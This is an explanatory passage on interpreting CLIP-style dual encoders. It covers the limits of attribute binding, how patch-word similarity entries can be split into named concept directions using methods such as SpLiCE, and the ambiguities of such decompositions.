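For captions with swapped attributes, the lead of one caption over the other may be very small. It can't exceed the distance between the two text embeddings, because the image embedding has length 1. If an encoder gives "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" nearly the same embedding, there is almost no lead to attribute, whatever the picture shows. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* reports a correlation of 0.99, across 14 models, between a ceiling on the lead and how difficult SugarCrepe's different kinds of captions are.

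### What a patch and a word have in common

A large entry for a patch and the word "gull" shows that their contribution vectors point in similar directions. It doesn't show whether the match comes from the shape of the wings, the color white or the sea behind the bird. The dot product sums hundreds of embedding coordinates, which have no obvious meaning individually.

Concept-level methods replace the coordinates with directions that people can name. Suppose that d_c is the direction for concept c, and that a word's contribution vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few such directions, with weights w_jc and a remainder ε_j. The entry then splits into

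$$A_{ij}=\sum_c w_{jc}\,(p_i\cdot d_c)+p_i\cdot\varepsilon_j$$

An entry of 0.05 for "gull" might consist of 0.01 from "bird", 0.03 from "sea" and a remainder of 0.01. This would suggest that the patch matches the bird's habitat more than the bird, which one could test with an image of the same gull in a parking lot.

Researchers usually apply this kind of analysis to whole embeddings. SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues, describes a CLIP embedding as a combination of a few concepts, and Zhang and colleagues use its vocabulary of more than 12,000 concepts for ABE. Bilgiç and colleagues use a similar decomposition to find the components that a text shares with other concepts. Baniecki and colleagues call concept-based work orthogonal to their own, and the formula shows how the two could be combined.

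The split of the score among concepts depends on the chosen vocabulary, and similar concepts make it ambiguous. If "sea" and "ocean" have nearly the same direction, a small change in the data can move the whole contribution from one to the other. If the remainder is large, the named concepts explain little of the match. A list of concepts also has the same weakness as a bag of words, since "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" describe both the original scene and the one with the colors swapped.
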